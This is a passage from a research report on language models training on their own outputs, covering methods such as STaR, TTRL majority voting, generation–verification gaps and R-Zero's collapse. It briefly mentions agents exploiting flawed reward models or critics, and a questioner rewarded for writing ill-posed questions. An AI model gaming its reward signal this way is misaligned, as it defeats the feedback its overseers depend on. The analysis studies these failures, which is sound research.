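Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind makes the most careful case for closed systems in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He argues that an agent trained in one can master any desired capability if three conditions hold.

The first is **feedback**, which must be informative enough and stay aligned with what an outside observer wants. Because the system is closed, the agent can't learn from the observer's own judgement and has to use a substitute, such as a reward function or a critic. If the substitute has a flaw, the agent may learn to exploit it. Reinforcement learning can't correct the flaw, because it changes only the agent's behaviour. For the agent to learn efficiently, the feedback also can't be too rare, too noisy or too late.

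The second is **coverage**. A self-improving agent determines what data it learns from, and that data has to stay broad enough to include everything the observer cares about. Good feedback does not guarantee this, because even a critic that always ranks the better of two answers higher is no help if the agent never produces the better one. The attack on KataGo described earlier shows that a program can play millions of strong games and still play very badly in positions that those games never reached.

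The third condition is **scale**, meaning enough computing power, memory and capacity to learn. Schaul sets it aside for most of the paper. He argues that if computing power keeps growing exponentially, a shortage of it is only temporary.

Scale is close to P4. P1 and P2 need feedback, and coverage matters most for P3 and P5. Schaul's main claim is nearly true by definition, since feedback that failed to produce the desired capability would not have been "sufficiently" informative and aligned. The conditions are still useful for deciding where to look when a loop stalls.

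Schaul's example is a hypothetical system that contains a proof checker, a collection of unproved statements and an agent that earns a reward for each new proof. The agent also invents lemmas, small results that help prove larger ones, and stores them for later. In the example, the mathematics it builds up eventually includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

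Schaul calls this system closed because nothing enters it from outside after it starts. It would not count as a closed loop in this report, because the proof checker is independent of the model. He acknowledges that the example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, and says no training method for language models at the time gave feedback good enough for the general case. Human preferences are aligned but come from outside the system. A reward model trained on those preferences can run inside it, but the agent can exploit the reward model.

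Schaul proposes having the agent play many "language games", each with its own rules and scoring. A reliable score for one narrow game, such as a negotiation over a price, is easier to design than a score for good use of language in general. This reduces the feedback problem but doesn't remove it, because something still has to decide which games are worth playing. Schaul suggests a critic that judges whole games by their results, which could be far less precise than one that judges every sentence. He concedes that there is no well-defined feedback for choosing games if the agent also invents them.

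### Why endless improvement may not be enough

Even if P2 is true and a model improves in every round forever, it may never reach a given level. Suppose the first round brings a gain of $g$ points, and each later gain is $q$ times the one before. This $q$ is the gain ratio. If it is constant and below 1, the total gain over infinitely many rounds is

$$g + gq + gq^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-q}$$

Suppose two models start at 60 points and gain 8 in the first round, on a scale where the best human expert scores 100. If the first has $q = 0.5$, its total gain is $8/0.5 = 16$, so it levels off at 76. If the second has $q = 0.9$, its total gain is $8/0.1 = 80$, so its limit is 140. Both models improve in every round, but only the second passes the human level, which it does in the seventh round.

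The two are hard to tell apart at first. Both have 68 points after one round, and after two they have 72 and 75.2. In this example, the model reaches 100 only if $q$ is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, it gets ever closer to 100 but never reaches it.

Chalmers raises the same possibility for his own argument. If a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then a 2.5% increase, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

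One can infer little from a few rounds, as the results from Yuan and colleagues show. Their two gains were 5.44 and 5.06 percentage points, so $q$ was about 0.93. If $q$ stayed at that value, the win rate would level off at about 88%. But if the final win rate had been 19.88% instead of 20.44%, $q$ would have been 0.83 and the limit about 41%. With 805 test prompts, chance could easily cause a difference of that size. The win rate is also measured against GPT-4 Turbo, so even 88% would not show that the model outperforms human experts.

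The formula also holds only if $q$ is constant. If $q$ changes from round to round, shrinking gains don't prove that there is a limit. If each gain is 8 divided by the number of the round (8, 4, 2.67, 2 and so on), the total grows without limit, and the model in the example would pass 100 in round 83.

Second, $q$ depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. Measured by accuracy, the gains halve each time, so $q = 0.5$. Measured by how often the error rate has halved, every round brings the same gain, so $q = 1$. On either scale, if the pattern continues and the best expert makes errors 1% of the time, the model will overtake that expert in the sixth round. Chalmers similarly argues that an argument for explosive growth in intelligence that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another. The choice of scale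 doesn't affect whether a model passes the human level, but it does affect a forecast that assumes a constant $q$.

### Combining the premises

The probability that all five premises are true is the product of their individual probabilities only if the premises are independent, and they probably aren't. If they were, and each had a 60% chance of being true, the probability would be $0.6^5$, or about 8%.

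Suppose they all depend on whether models can learn to judge work that is well beyond what they can produce, and that there is a 50% chance that they can. If they can, each premise has a 95% chance of being true. If they can't, each has a 25% chance. Each premise still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is now

$$0.5 \times 0.95^5 + 0.5 \times 0.25^5 \approx 39\%$$

This is almost five times the first answer. Multiplying works if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In this example those probabilities are about 60%, 80%, 90%, 94% and 95%. They rise because each true premise is evidence that models can judge such work.

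Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid assigning probabilities near 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

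Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied that the probability he gave each stage already assumed that the earlier stages had succeeded, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes the opposite mistake. In a passage reprinted on the website Farnam Street, he reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen.

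Correlation can also make the premises less likely to all be true. If gains continue only when each round uses ten times as much computing power as the last, then P4 becomes less likely as P2 requires more rounds. Two premises that each have a 60% chance of being true have a 36% chance of both being true if they are independent, but that chance can be as low as 20% if they conflict.

The chance that all five premises are true also differs from the chance that the conclusion is true. If self-training stalled, researchers could still build a superhuman system in some other way, perhaps with a model's help.

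The example's estimate is probably too high for P5. It puts the chance of P5 at 95% if the other four premises are true, but those four could all be true of Go, programming and mathematics without making it much more likely that a model can learn to judge a poem.

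## How a model can learn from its own answers

According to P1, a model can obtain training data that is better than its current average output. The objection for a closed loop is that everything a model writes comes from its weights and the prompt, so training on that text seems unable to teach it anything new.

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes the objection precise. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $M$ a model, and $M'$ a successor that differs from $M$ only through training on what $M$ wrote. Then

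$$I(W; M') \le I(W; M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Copying, shuffling or summarising a message can lose information about its source but can't add any. If a model's weights contain no trace of last night's football scores, no amount of practice will produce them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, and ask why it should ever help.

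With an external checker, the inequality no longer applies, because the successor also depends on the checker's verdicts, and these carry information about the world. If a model is right with probability $p$, a correct verdict on one answer supplies on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 0.88 bits at a success rate of 30% and only 0.08 bits at 1%, where the verdict is nearly always the expected "wrong". This is very little compared with the text of the answer, but it may be exactly what the model was missing.

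A closed loop has no such supply, but it can still improve, because mutual information doesn't measure how much computation it takes to use the information. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so by this measure a beginner who has read the rules has as much information about the best moves as a champion. The champion is better because they can use it within a few minutes. Huang and colleagues suggest that language models similarly contain "hidden knowledge" that takes a lot of computation to extract, and that self-training extracts it in advance. The objection therefore rules out learning new facts in a closed loop, but not getting better at reasoning from facts the model already has.

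### One round, step by step

The historical first case is the Self-Taught Reasoner, mentioned earlier as an example of self-training with an external checker. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, tested it on GPT-J, a base model with six billion weights. In full, one round works as follows:

1. The researchers show the model about ten questions with worked solutions, so that it imitates the format.
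2. The model reasons its way to an answer for each question in a large training set, and a program keeps only the solutions whose answers match a key.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The researchers delete the hint before training, as if the model had managed without it.
4. They train the original base model on everything they kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

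GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, rose from 36.6% to 72.5% over repeated rounds of training on its own reasoning. When trained to give answers directly, GPT-J scored only 60.0%, and GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. Both versions of GPT-J were trained with the same answer key, so the additional 12.5 points presumably came from the reasoning the model wrote for itself. On school mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

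The hints in step 3 are a way around the cold-start problem, but the model still needs some initial ability. GPT-2, an older model, couldn't start improving even on addition.

A bigger problem is that the answer key can only be used to check the final answer, not the reasoning. Guessing gets a fifth of five-option questions right. Some of the solutions that passed merely asserted that the chosen option had whatever property the question asked for. The researchers also tried sampling more varied answers, but this mostly produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and training on these made the model worse.

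According to *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, this kind of training often makes a model much less calibrated, meaning that its confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right. This matters a lot if the model must later judge its own answers, though it would matter little if an answer key were always available.

A successor, V-STaR, uses the discarded wrong solutions to train a judge alongside the model. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a review of such methods, reports test accuracy gains of 4% to 17% on common programming and mathematics benchmarks.

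### Judging without an answer key

Most questions don't come with an answer key. In the self-rewarding method described earlier, the model scores its own answers, and training favours those with high scores. The quality of the training data therefore depends on the quality of the scores.

Yuan and colleagues measured how well the model judged answers by how often it ranked a pair in the same order as people had. Agreement was 65.1% for a model trained only to answer questions, and 78.7% after it had also trained on examples of grading. Two rounds of self-training raised it to 81.7%. More than four fifths of the total improvement therefore came from the grading examples, which the researchers had selected using human rankings.

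The judge was also sensitive to its instructions, and a differently worded five-point scale lowered the 65.1% to 26.6%. The average length of the model's answers more than doubled over the two rounds, which makes the rising win rates harder to interpret because judges tend to prefer longer answers. The researchers' own blind comparisons showed the same trend as GPT-4's, so longer answers probably don't explain all of the improvement. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole, to address the method's weakness in mathematics.

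A simpler approach is to treat the model's most common answer as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 answers to each question and used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give the most common one, without using an answer key. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

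The model trained on the test questions without their answers, and it also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. More surprisingly, it became more accurate than the original model's majority vote. This was possible because the researchers kept taking new votes during training, so the labels improved along with the model.

Voting works well when a model's correct answers are all the same and its wrong answers differ from one another. If 30% of its answers to a problem are correct and the other 70% are spread over dozens of different numbers, the correct answer wins easily. Wrong answers are more likely to match when there are only a few options. This may be why the results were much weaker on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the changes for six models ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9.

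When a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, taking more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model votes 101 times. If it picks the right answer 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if it picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error from taking too few votes, which shrinks exponentially as votes are added, from the error of a wrong majority, which doesn't shrink. Without outside supervision, a wrong majority generally can't be detected, because the votes can agree just as strongly on a wrong answer as on a right one.

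When the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote each round. Checking answers with a tool can break this cycle, but then the model no longer learns only from its own answers. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) still relies on the model's own answers, but accepts the most common one only if the consensus is strong. This reduces noise but can't catch a mistake on which nearly all the samples agree.

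### The generation–verification gap

Scoring and voting both give some answers more weight than others, so one can measure their value in the same way. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a quantity called the generation–verification gap.

Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability that model $f$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $J(f)$ be the model's average true score, such as its accuracy. A judge $g$ assigns each answer a score $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$, and a rule $w$ turns this score into a weight. The simplest rule gives weight 1 to answers that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. The reweighted model is

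$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat{u}_g(x,y))$$

and the gap is the improvement in the average true score:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model, which judges its own answers. If 50% of all its answers are right, and 58% of the answers it accepts are right, the gap is 8 percentage points.

P1 essentially requires a positive gap. For the gap to be positive, better answers to the same question must get higher weights on average, but the judge doesn't have to be good. The answers must also vary, since no judge can improve a sample of identical answers. The gain from one round of training is at least the gap minus the accuracy the model loses by imitating the selected answers imperfectly. Song and colleagues note that this loss is often small.

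Small errors by the judge can still spoil the data. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability $p$, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.2(1-p)}$$

For $p$ = 30%, this is 0.27/0.41, or about 66%. For $p$ = 1%, it is 0.009/0.207, or about 4%. The judge is equally good in both cases, but at 1% there are so many wrong answers that the few it wrongly accepts greatly outnumber the correct ones. An exact checker never accepts a wrong answer, but it has to wait for a correct one:

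| Model's success rate | Accepted answers that are correct (fallible judge) | Answers needed per success (exact checker) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 33% | 10 |
| 1% | 4.3% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1,000 |

The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4.5, whatever the success rate. At a success rate of 1%, it would have to accept fewer than 1% of wrong answers for half the accepted answers to be correct. The exact checker needs many attempts when correct answers are rare. With 64 attempts per problem and a 1% success rate, about 53% of problems yield no correct answer.

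P1 is easy to satisfy here, since data that is 96% wrong is still better than output that is 99% wrong. If the judge's errors were random, filtering the accepted answers again would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by another 4.5. But a model that accepts a bad argument once will probably accept it again, so a second pass may remove very few of the remaining mistakes.

Combining different ways of judging helps somewhat, because they make partly different mistakes. Song and colleagues had models judge answers by giving a probability of "correct", a score out of ten with a justification, or a yes or no with a justification. For the largest Qwen-2 model, each method alone had a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65 points. These gaps are far smaller than the 36 points that the imaginary judge achieves at a 30% success rate.

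### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use what they call sharpening to explain why a model can recognise a better answer than it usually gives. Sharpening is training that concentrates the model's probability on the answers it already rates most highly.

In the simplest version, the model's rating of an answer is the probability it gives to the whole text. A model that writes one token at a time can easily miss its own highest-rated answer. Suppose it begins with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. After A, each of ten continuations is equally likely, so each full answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation follows 90% of the time, so that full answer has a probability of 36%. The B answer is the most likely, but a model that always picks the most likely next step begins with A, so it never produces that answer.

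A finished answer is easy to rate by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the answer with the highest rating is NP-hard in the worst case, so probably no method is always fast. This difference in difficulty is one source of a generation–verification gap. One can approximate the search by sampling, say, 50 answers and keeping the most likely one. Training on answers selected this way teaches the model to give such answers on the first try.

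The mathematics also shows how sharpening can go wrong. In the reinforcement learning version, a parameter $\beta$ controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one, and the ideal result is

$$f_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 66%, 24% and 11%. Accuracy on this question rises by 16 points if the first answer is correct and falls by 6 points if the second is. In the second case, the model also becomes more confident in the first answer, which is wrong.

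So sharpening helps only if the model's ratings track correctness. They usually did in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones for every combination of model and task. The researchers then trained two small models on the most likely of 50 samples and compared their accuracy with that from picking the most likely token at each step. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by about 19% (in relative terms) on competition mathematics and 12% on logic puzzles, but by only 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B's rose by 9%, give or take almost 6, on competition mathematics. These figures are probably on the high side, because the researchers had chosen combinations that looked promising and reported the best point during training.

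In other cases, results got worse when the likeliest answer was chosen from a larger number of samples. Every extra token lowers the probability of a text, so choosing by probability favours short answers, which leave out the reasoning that helps a model get the right result. Weak models also rated answers unreliably.

Majority voting and scoring by the model can be explained the same way, with a different rating in place of probability. For any rating, the number of samples needed depends on how often the model already produces the answers it rates highest. If the best-rated answer has a probability of one in a million, a method that relies on sampling needs about a million samples to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that methods that can only sample from the base model and look up probabilities cannot avoid some dependence of this kind, although active exploration can avoid it when the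 model has a suitable mathematical structure.

### When the gap is missing or illusory

Song and colleagues used four-by-four Sudoku puzzles to test whether language models judge answers better than they produce them. Checking a completed grid takes only a few simple comparisons, yet only the largest of the four Qwen-2 models, with 72 billion weights, benefited from filtering its answers by its own judgement. It solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. The three smaller models gained essentially nothing. Evidently, filtering helps only if the model can carry out the check, however simple it is. On questions of plain fact, filtering added less than one point at every model size, as a model that doesn't know an answer can't recognise it either.

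With a suitable method of judging, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily as pretraining used more computing power. But when the researchers kept the same judge and used a stronger model to write the answers, the gap shrank, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. A model therefore has to get better at judging as it gets better at answering. The models they tested did so, but all of them were from 2024 or earlier, so this is only weak evidence about models that are better than any human expert.

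Self-preference is another problem. When models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. If a model gives nearly all its answers full marks, its scores are little help in choosing between them.

A gap can also appear larger than it is. In some of the experiments by Song and colleagues, accuracy after one round rose by more than the gap could explain. The models had learned to format their answers as the test required, so the scoring program recognised correct answers that it had previously missed. Anyone who looked only at scores before and after training would have mistaken this for better reasoning.

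Attempts at self-correction often fail for similar reasons. If a model criticises its own solution and then revises it, any mistake the criticism misses will remain in the revision. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) cite earlier findings that models rarely fix their own reasoning errors without outside feedback, and they report similar results from their own experiments. Over repeated rounds of revision, the model gave its solutions higher scores, but their accuracy stagnated. On difficult science questions, accuracy was 11.5% before revision and 11.4% after.

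### Training the judge as well

Wu and Raghunathan tried to fix this by training the judge. Answer keys can teach a judge that a solution is wrong but not where it goes wrong, and a model needs the location of the error to revise its solution. They noticed that a model that can't find the flaw in a solution often can if it also sees a correct one, because it only has to compare the two.

Self-trained verification uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Both receive a problem and an attempted solution, but only the teacher receives a reference solution. The student writes a verdict and comments, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. A second reward, based on the answer key, encourages correct verdicts. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

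This is not a closed loop. The reference solutions are outside information, and the judge learns to do without them.

The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, write and revise solutions for up to 20 rounds. They tested it on two sets of mathematics problems: a "Hard" set, which it had solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, and a "Hardest" set, which it had failed in all 32 attempts. With an untrained judge, the model ended at 20.6% on the Hard set. With the trained judge, it reached 27.4% on the Hard set and 5.5% on the Hardest set, about double its score on the Hardest set with an untrained judge.

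Other ways to train the judge did much worse. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped slightly. Having GPT-5.2 grade its comments had little effect, and so did training it to imitate the teacher's comments. The imitation result is surprising because the method that worked best used the same teacher. The researchers' explanation is that imitation trains the judge only on text the teacher wrote, so the judge does poorly once its own comments start to differ from the teacher's.

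The trained judge could also be smaller than the model it judged. A judge with four billion weights did nearly as well on the Hard set, at 26.4%. This is a mildly encouraging sign that weaker judges can guide stronger models, though both models were small and the problems all had known answers.

The more important result for self-improvement came from training the model that writes the solutions. Wu and Raghunathan first trained it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards until it stopped improving. They then continued the training with the judge's comments included. The model made an attempt, read the comments and revised, and it earned a reward if its final answer matched the key. They measured its accuracy on first attempts, with no judge present:

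| | Hardest set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary reinforcement learning had levelled off | 10.7% | 36.7% |
| After further training with the judge's comments | 14.7% | 47.7% |

Training with ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of extra steps brought no gain. A model that plateaus under one training method may therefore still be able to learn more under another, even from the same problems and answer key.

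It is less clear how much of this gain came from the better judge. In a separate comparison, the model commented on its own attempts with no reference solutions at any stage, though the researchers still used the answer key to determine which revisions earned a reward. Accuracy on first attempts, averaged over both sets, rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. It reached 31.2% with the trained judge, so about four fifths of the improvement came from practice at revising. The trained judge made more of a difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

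An unsolved problem has no reference solution to give a teacher. The judge could still be useful if it learned on solved problems and the skill carried over to unsolved ones. The skill did carry over to test problems that weren't in the judge's training data, but these had known answers and were similar in kind and difficulty to the training problems.

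## What happens when self-training is repeated

According to P2, training on selected answers makes a model better, and the gains continue over many rounds. One round often helps, but fewer experiments test a fifth or a tenth, because each round requires a full cycle of sampling, judging and training. Among the longer runs, one closed loop had nearly stalled by its third round, another left the model worse than it was at the start, and one tiny model kept improving for more than 80 rounds.

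### Three rounds of logic puzzles

The puzzles about truth-tellers and liars that Qi and colleagues used are a clean test of a strict closed loop, because every puzzle has exactly one solution. The researchers started with Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion weights, and trained it on puzzles about two or three people. For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and voted 16 times on each. The researchers repeated this on the same puzzles and tested every version on new puzzles about two to eight people:

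| Closed-loop rounds | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% |

The gains in pass@1 were 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, so the gain ratio $q$ was about 0.3 both times. If $q$ stayed at that level, all later rounds together would add only about 0.3 points. Pass@32 hardly changed, which fits the sharpening explanation that the model became more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

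Even the 0.8-point gain may not be real, because the researchers tried four vote thresholds in the second and third rounds, and these figures are the best of the four. In the third round, the other three thresholds gave 42.6%, 42.5% and 40.4%, all below the 43.3% from which the round started.

The model could still learn a lot from the puzzles, but only when the known answers replaced its own votes, a setup called oracle supervision. One oracle round after one closed round raised accuracy to 53.2%, and one after two closed rounds raised it to 52.6%. Two oracle rounds, the second on harder puzzles, gave 53.3%, so a closed first round prepared the model about as well as an oracle one.

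Those verdicts had improved after the first round. In a sample of 100 solutions, half of them correct, the untrained model accepted 26 correct and 21 wrong ones. After one round, it accepted 31 correct and 9 wrong ones. By the earlier calculation, its filtering now multiplied the odds that an accepted solution was correct by about 3.4, up from 1.2. Perhaps the second round still helped less because the model misjudged the same puzzles it kept failing.

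The gain from self-training depended heavily on model size. A model with one billion weights rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% at the best threshold and got worse at the other three. A model with 12 billion weights rose from 47.5% to 51.1%, and to 52.8% when it trained on pairs of a rejected draft and an approved revision. One round of oracle supervision raised the same model to 53.6%, so its own judgement was nearly as useful as an answer key. These results come from a single round of training, so they are not evidence about what a second or third would add.

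On ordinary mathematics, the smaller Gemma model gained much less. Its score on MATH-500, a common benchmark, rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, 78.1% and then 78.3% over three rounds, with the gains shrinking in much the same way.

### A formula for the limit

Sun and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why gains shrink. They measure uncertainty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an answer, averaged over many questions. Let $U_s$ be the uncertainty of the answers that the model normally gives, and $U_v$ that of the best answers it picks from several of its own samples. Lower is better for both, and the gap $G = U_s - U_v$ drives the improvement:

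$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b$$

Here $t$ is training time, $\alpha$ determines how fast the ordinary answers improve and $\beta$ how fast the selected ones do. The constants $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly a given gap drives learning. If $G_0$ is the gap at the start, the solution is an exponential approach to a limit:

$$U_s(t) \approx U_{s,\infty} + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

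$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)$$

Here the gain ratio is constant, with $q = e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)}$ per unit of time. The total improvement is the usable part of the initial gap, $G_0 - b/k$, divided by $1 - \beta/\alpha$. Suppose the usable gap is 10 units. If the selected answers never get better ($\beta = 0$), the model improves by 10 units in total. If they improve half as fast as the ordinary answers, the total is 20, and if they improve 90% as fast, it is 100. If they improve equally fast, the gap never closes and the model keeps improving indefinitely.

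Sun and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, and the limit follows from that assumption, so the theory doesn't prove that a closed loop must have a limit. The assumption agreed with their measurements, in which the gap narrowed over ten passes of training and exponential curves fitted the uncertainty well. Over the same ten passes, the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on the competition mathematics problems it was training on.

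$U_s$ measures uncertainty, not accuracy, so a model that grows surer of its wrong answers also scores better on it. More importantly, these equations can describe only a loop that levels off, not one in which the model gets worse once the usable gap is gone.

### Fifteen rounds of R-Zero

R-Zero, a method from 2025, closes the loop further by having the model write the questions too. It starts with two copies of one base model, a questioner and a solver. The solver answers each new question several times. If $\hat p$ is the share of its answers that match the most common one, the questioner's reward is

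$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the same batch. The reward is zero if all the answers agree and highest if half of them do, so the questioner learns to write questions that are difficult for the solver but not hopeless. The solver then trains on questions with a middling level of agreement, with its most common answer counted as correct. The two copies take turns.

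Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested it on 500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
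| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

This is much worse than saturation, because by the last round the model was less reliable, there were fewer problems it could solve at all, and it had fewer ways to solve them.

Two other teams saw the same pattern with the same base model. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% by round three, then fell to 42.9% by round five. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) continued to round ten, where the model scored 11.6 points below its starting level. In *R-Diverse*, a larger version with eight billion weights declined less, from 54.7% to 53.1% by round five, and remained above its initial 49.2%.

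Wang and colleagues wanted a warning sign that would appear before accuracy falls. After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then compare how well it predicts the next round's text with how well it predicts the text it trained on:

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

where $D_t$ is the data from round $t$ and $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average loss per token. If the small model has learned the old data perfectly, this equals

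$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new distribution of text, $P_t$, differs from the old one. The entropy $H$ measures variety.

Suppose that only the topic of a question matters, and that 90% of one round's questions are about algebra and 10% are about geometry. If the next round is split evenly, $C$ is about 0.88, so there is something new to learn. If the next round has the same mix, $C$ is zero. $C$ is also zero if an evenly split round is followed by one that is all algebra, because the divergence and the loss of variety cancel out. A value of zero can therefore mean either repetition or narrowing. $C$ can also be high for worthless text, such as random letters, which are very hard to predict.

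$C$ still worked well as an early warning that accuracy was about to peak. In the R-Zero run, it reached zero in round three, one round before the peak. In runs of six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before the peak. Stopping after $C$ had been low for two rounds in a row gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule and about 47% for the best possible stopping point.

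Stopping self-training at the right time preserves the gains but doesn't add to them. Once the loop had stopped improving the model, Wang and colleagues gained a further 2.1 points on the mathematics benchmarks by adding outside problems, so the loop was no longer closed.

### How the questions go wrong

R-Zero declines, while the Gemma experiment only stalled, largely because of the questions each one used. Qi and colleagues' puzzles were always well posed, but nothing in R-Zero checks that a question has an answer.

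Li, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol judge 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The rest of the fifth-round questions had missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions.

The reward encourages this. A solver's answers may be split because a question is hard or because it has no definite answer, and $\hat p$ is the same in both cases. A questioner that leaves out a necessary condition can therefore earn as much as one that writes a difficult problem. The filter for middling agreement has the same flaw, and in round five it reduced the share of valid questions from 39.5% to 27.6%.

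To test whether invalid questions harm training, the researchers trained the solver on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version had 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol repaired in the second version while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The solver ended at 46.5% with the original set and 49.9% with the repaired one, so invalid questions explain part of the decline.

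The other problem is that the questions become repetitive. The R-Diverse team had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over R-Zero's run. The penalty for similar wording didn't prevent this, because a problem about chickens and rabbits can be rewritten about cars and wheels and still need the same steps. In the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the questions that Li, Huang and colleagues sampled. The wording measure split the most common type into 22 groups, so each received only a small penalty.

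Three remedies from 2026 address this:

- R-Diverse translates each question into a short program that would solve it, and penalises questions whose programs resemble any earlier one. It also mixes old questions into each round.
- R-Quest, the method in *Questioning the Questions*, first teaches the solver to reply "invalid" to a flawed question. It then rejects a new question if the base model finds the same task among eight others from the batch. If 10% of the batch is the same type of task, such a question has about a 43% chance of passing. If 30% is, the chance is about 6%.
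- Prism, which Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, presents, divides mathematics into 128 regions and pays a bonus for questions from rarely visited ones. It beat R-Zero by about four points on two of seven benchmarks.

These methods prevent the early collapse. R-Diverse reached 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five; by then, R-Zero had lost nearly all its gains. The questions also became harder. The solver from the first round answered 55% of first-round questions correctly but only 41% of fifth-round questions. R-Quest had its highest score in round ten, 5.75 points above the base model.

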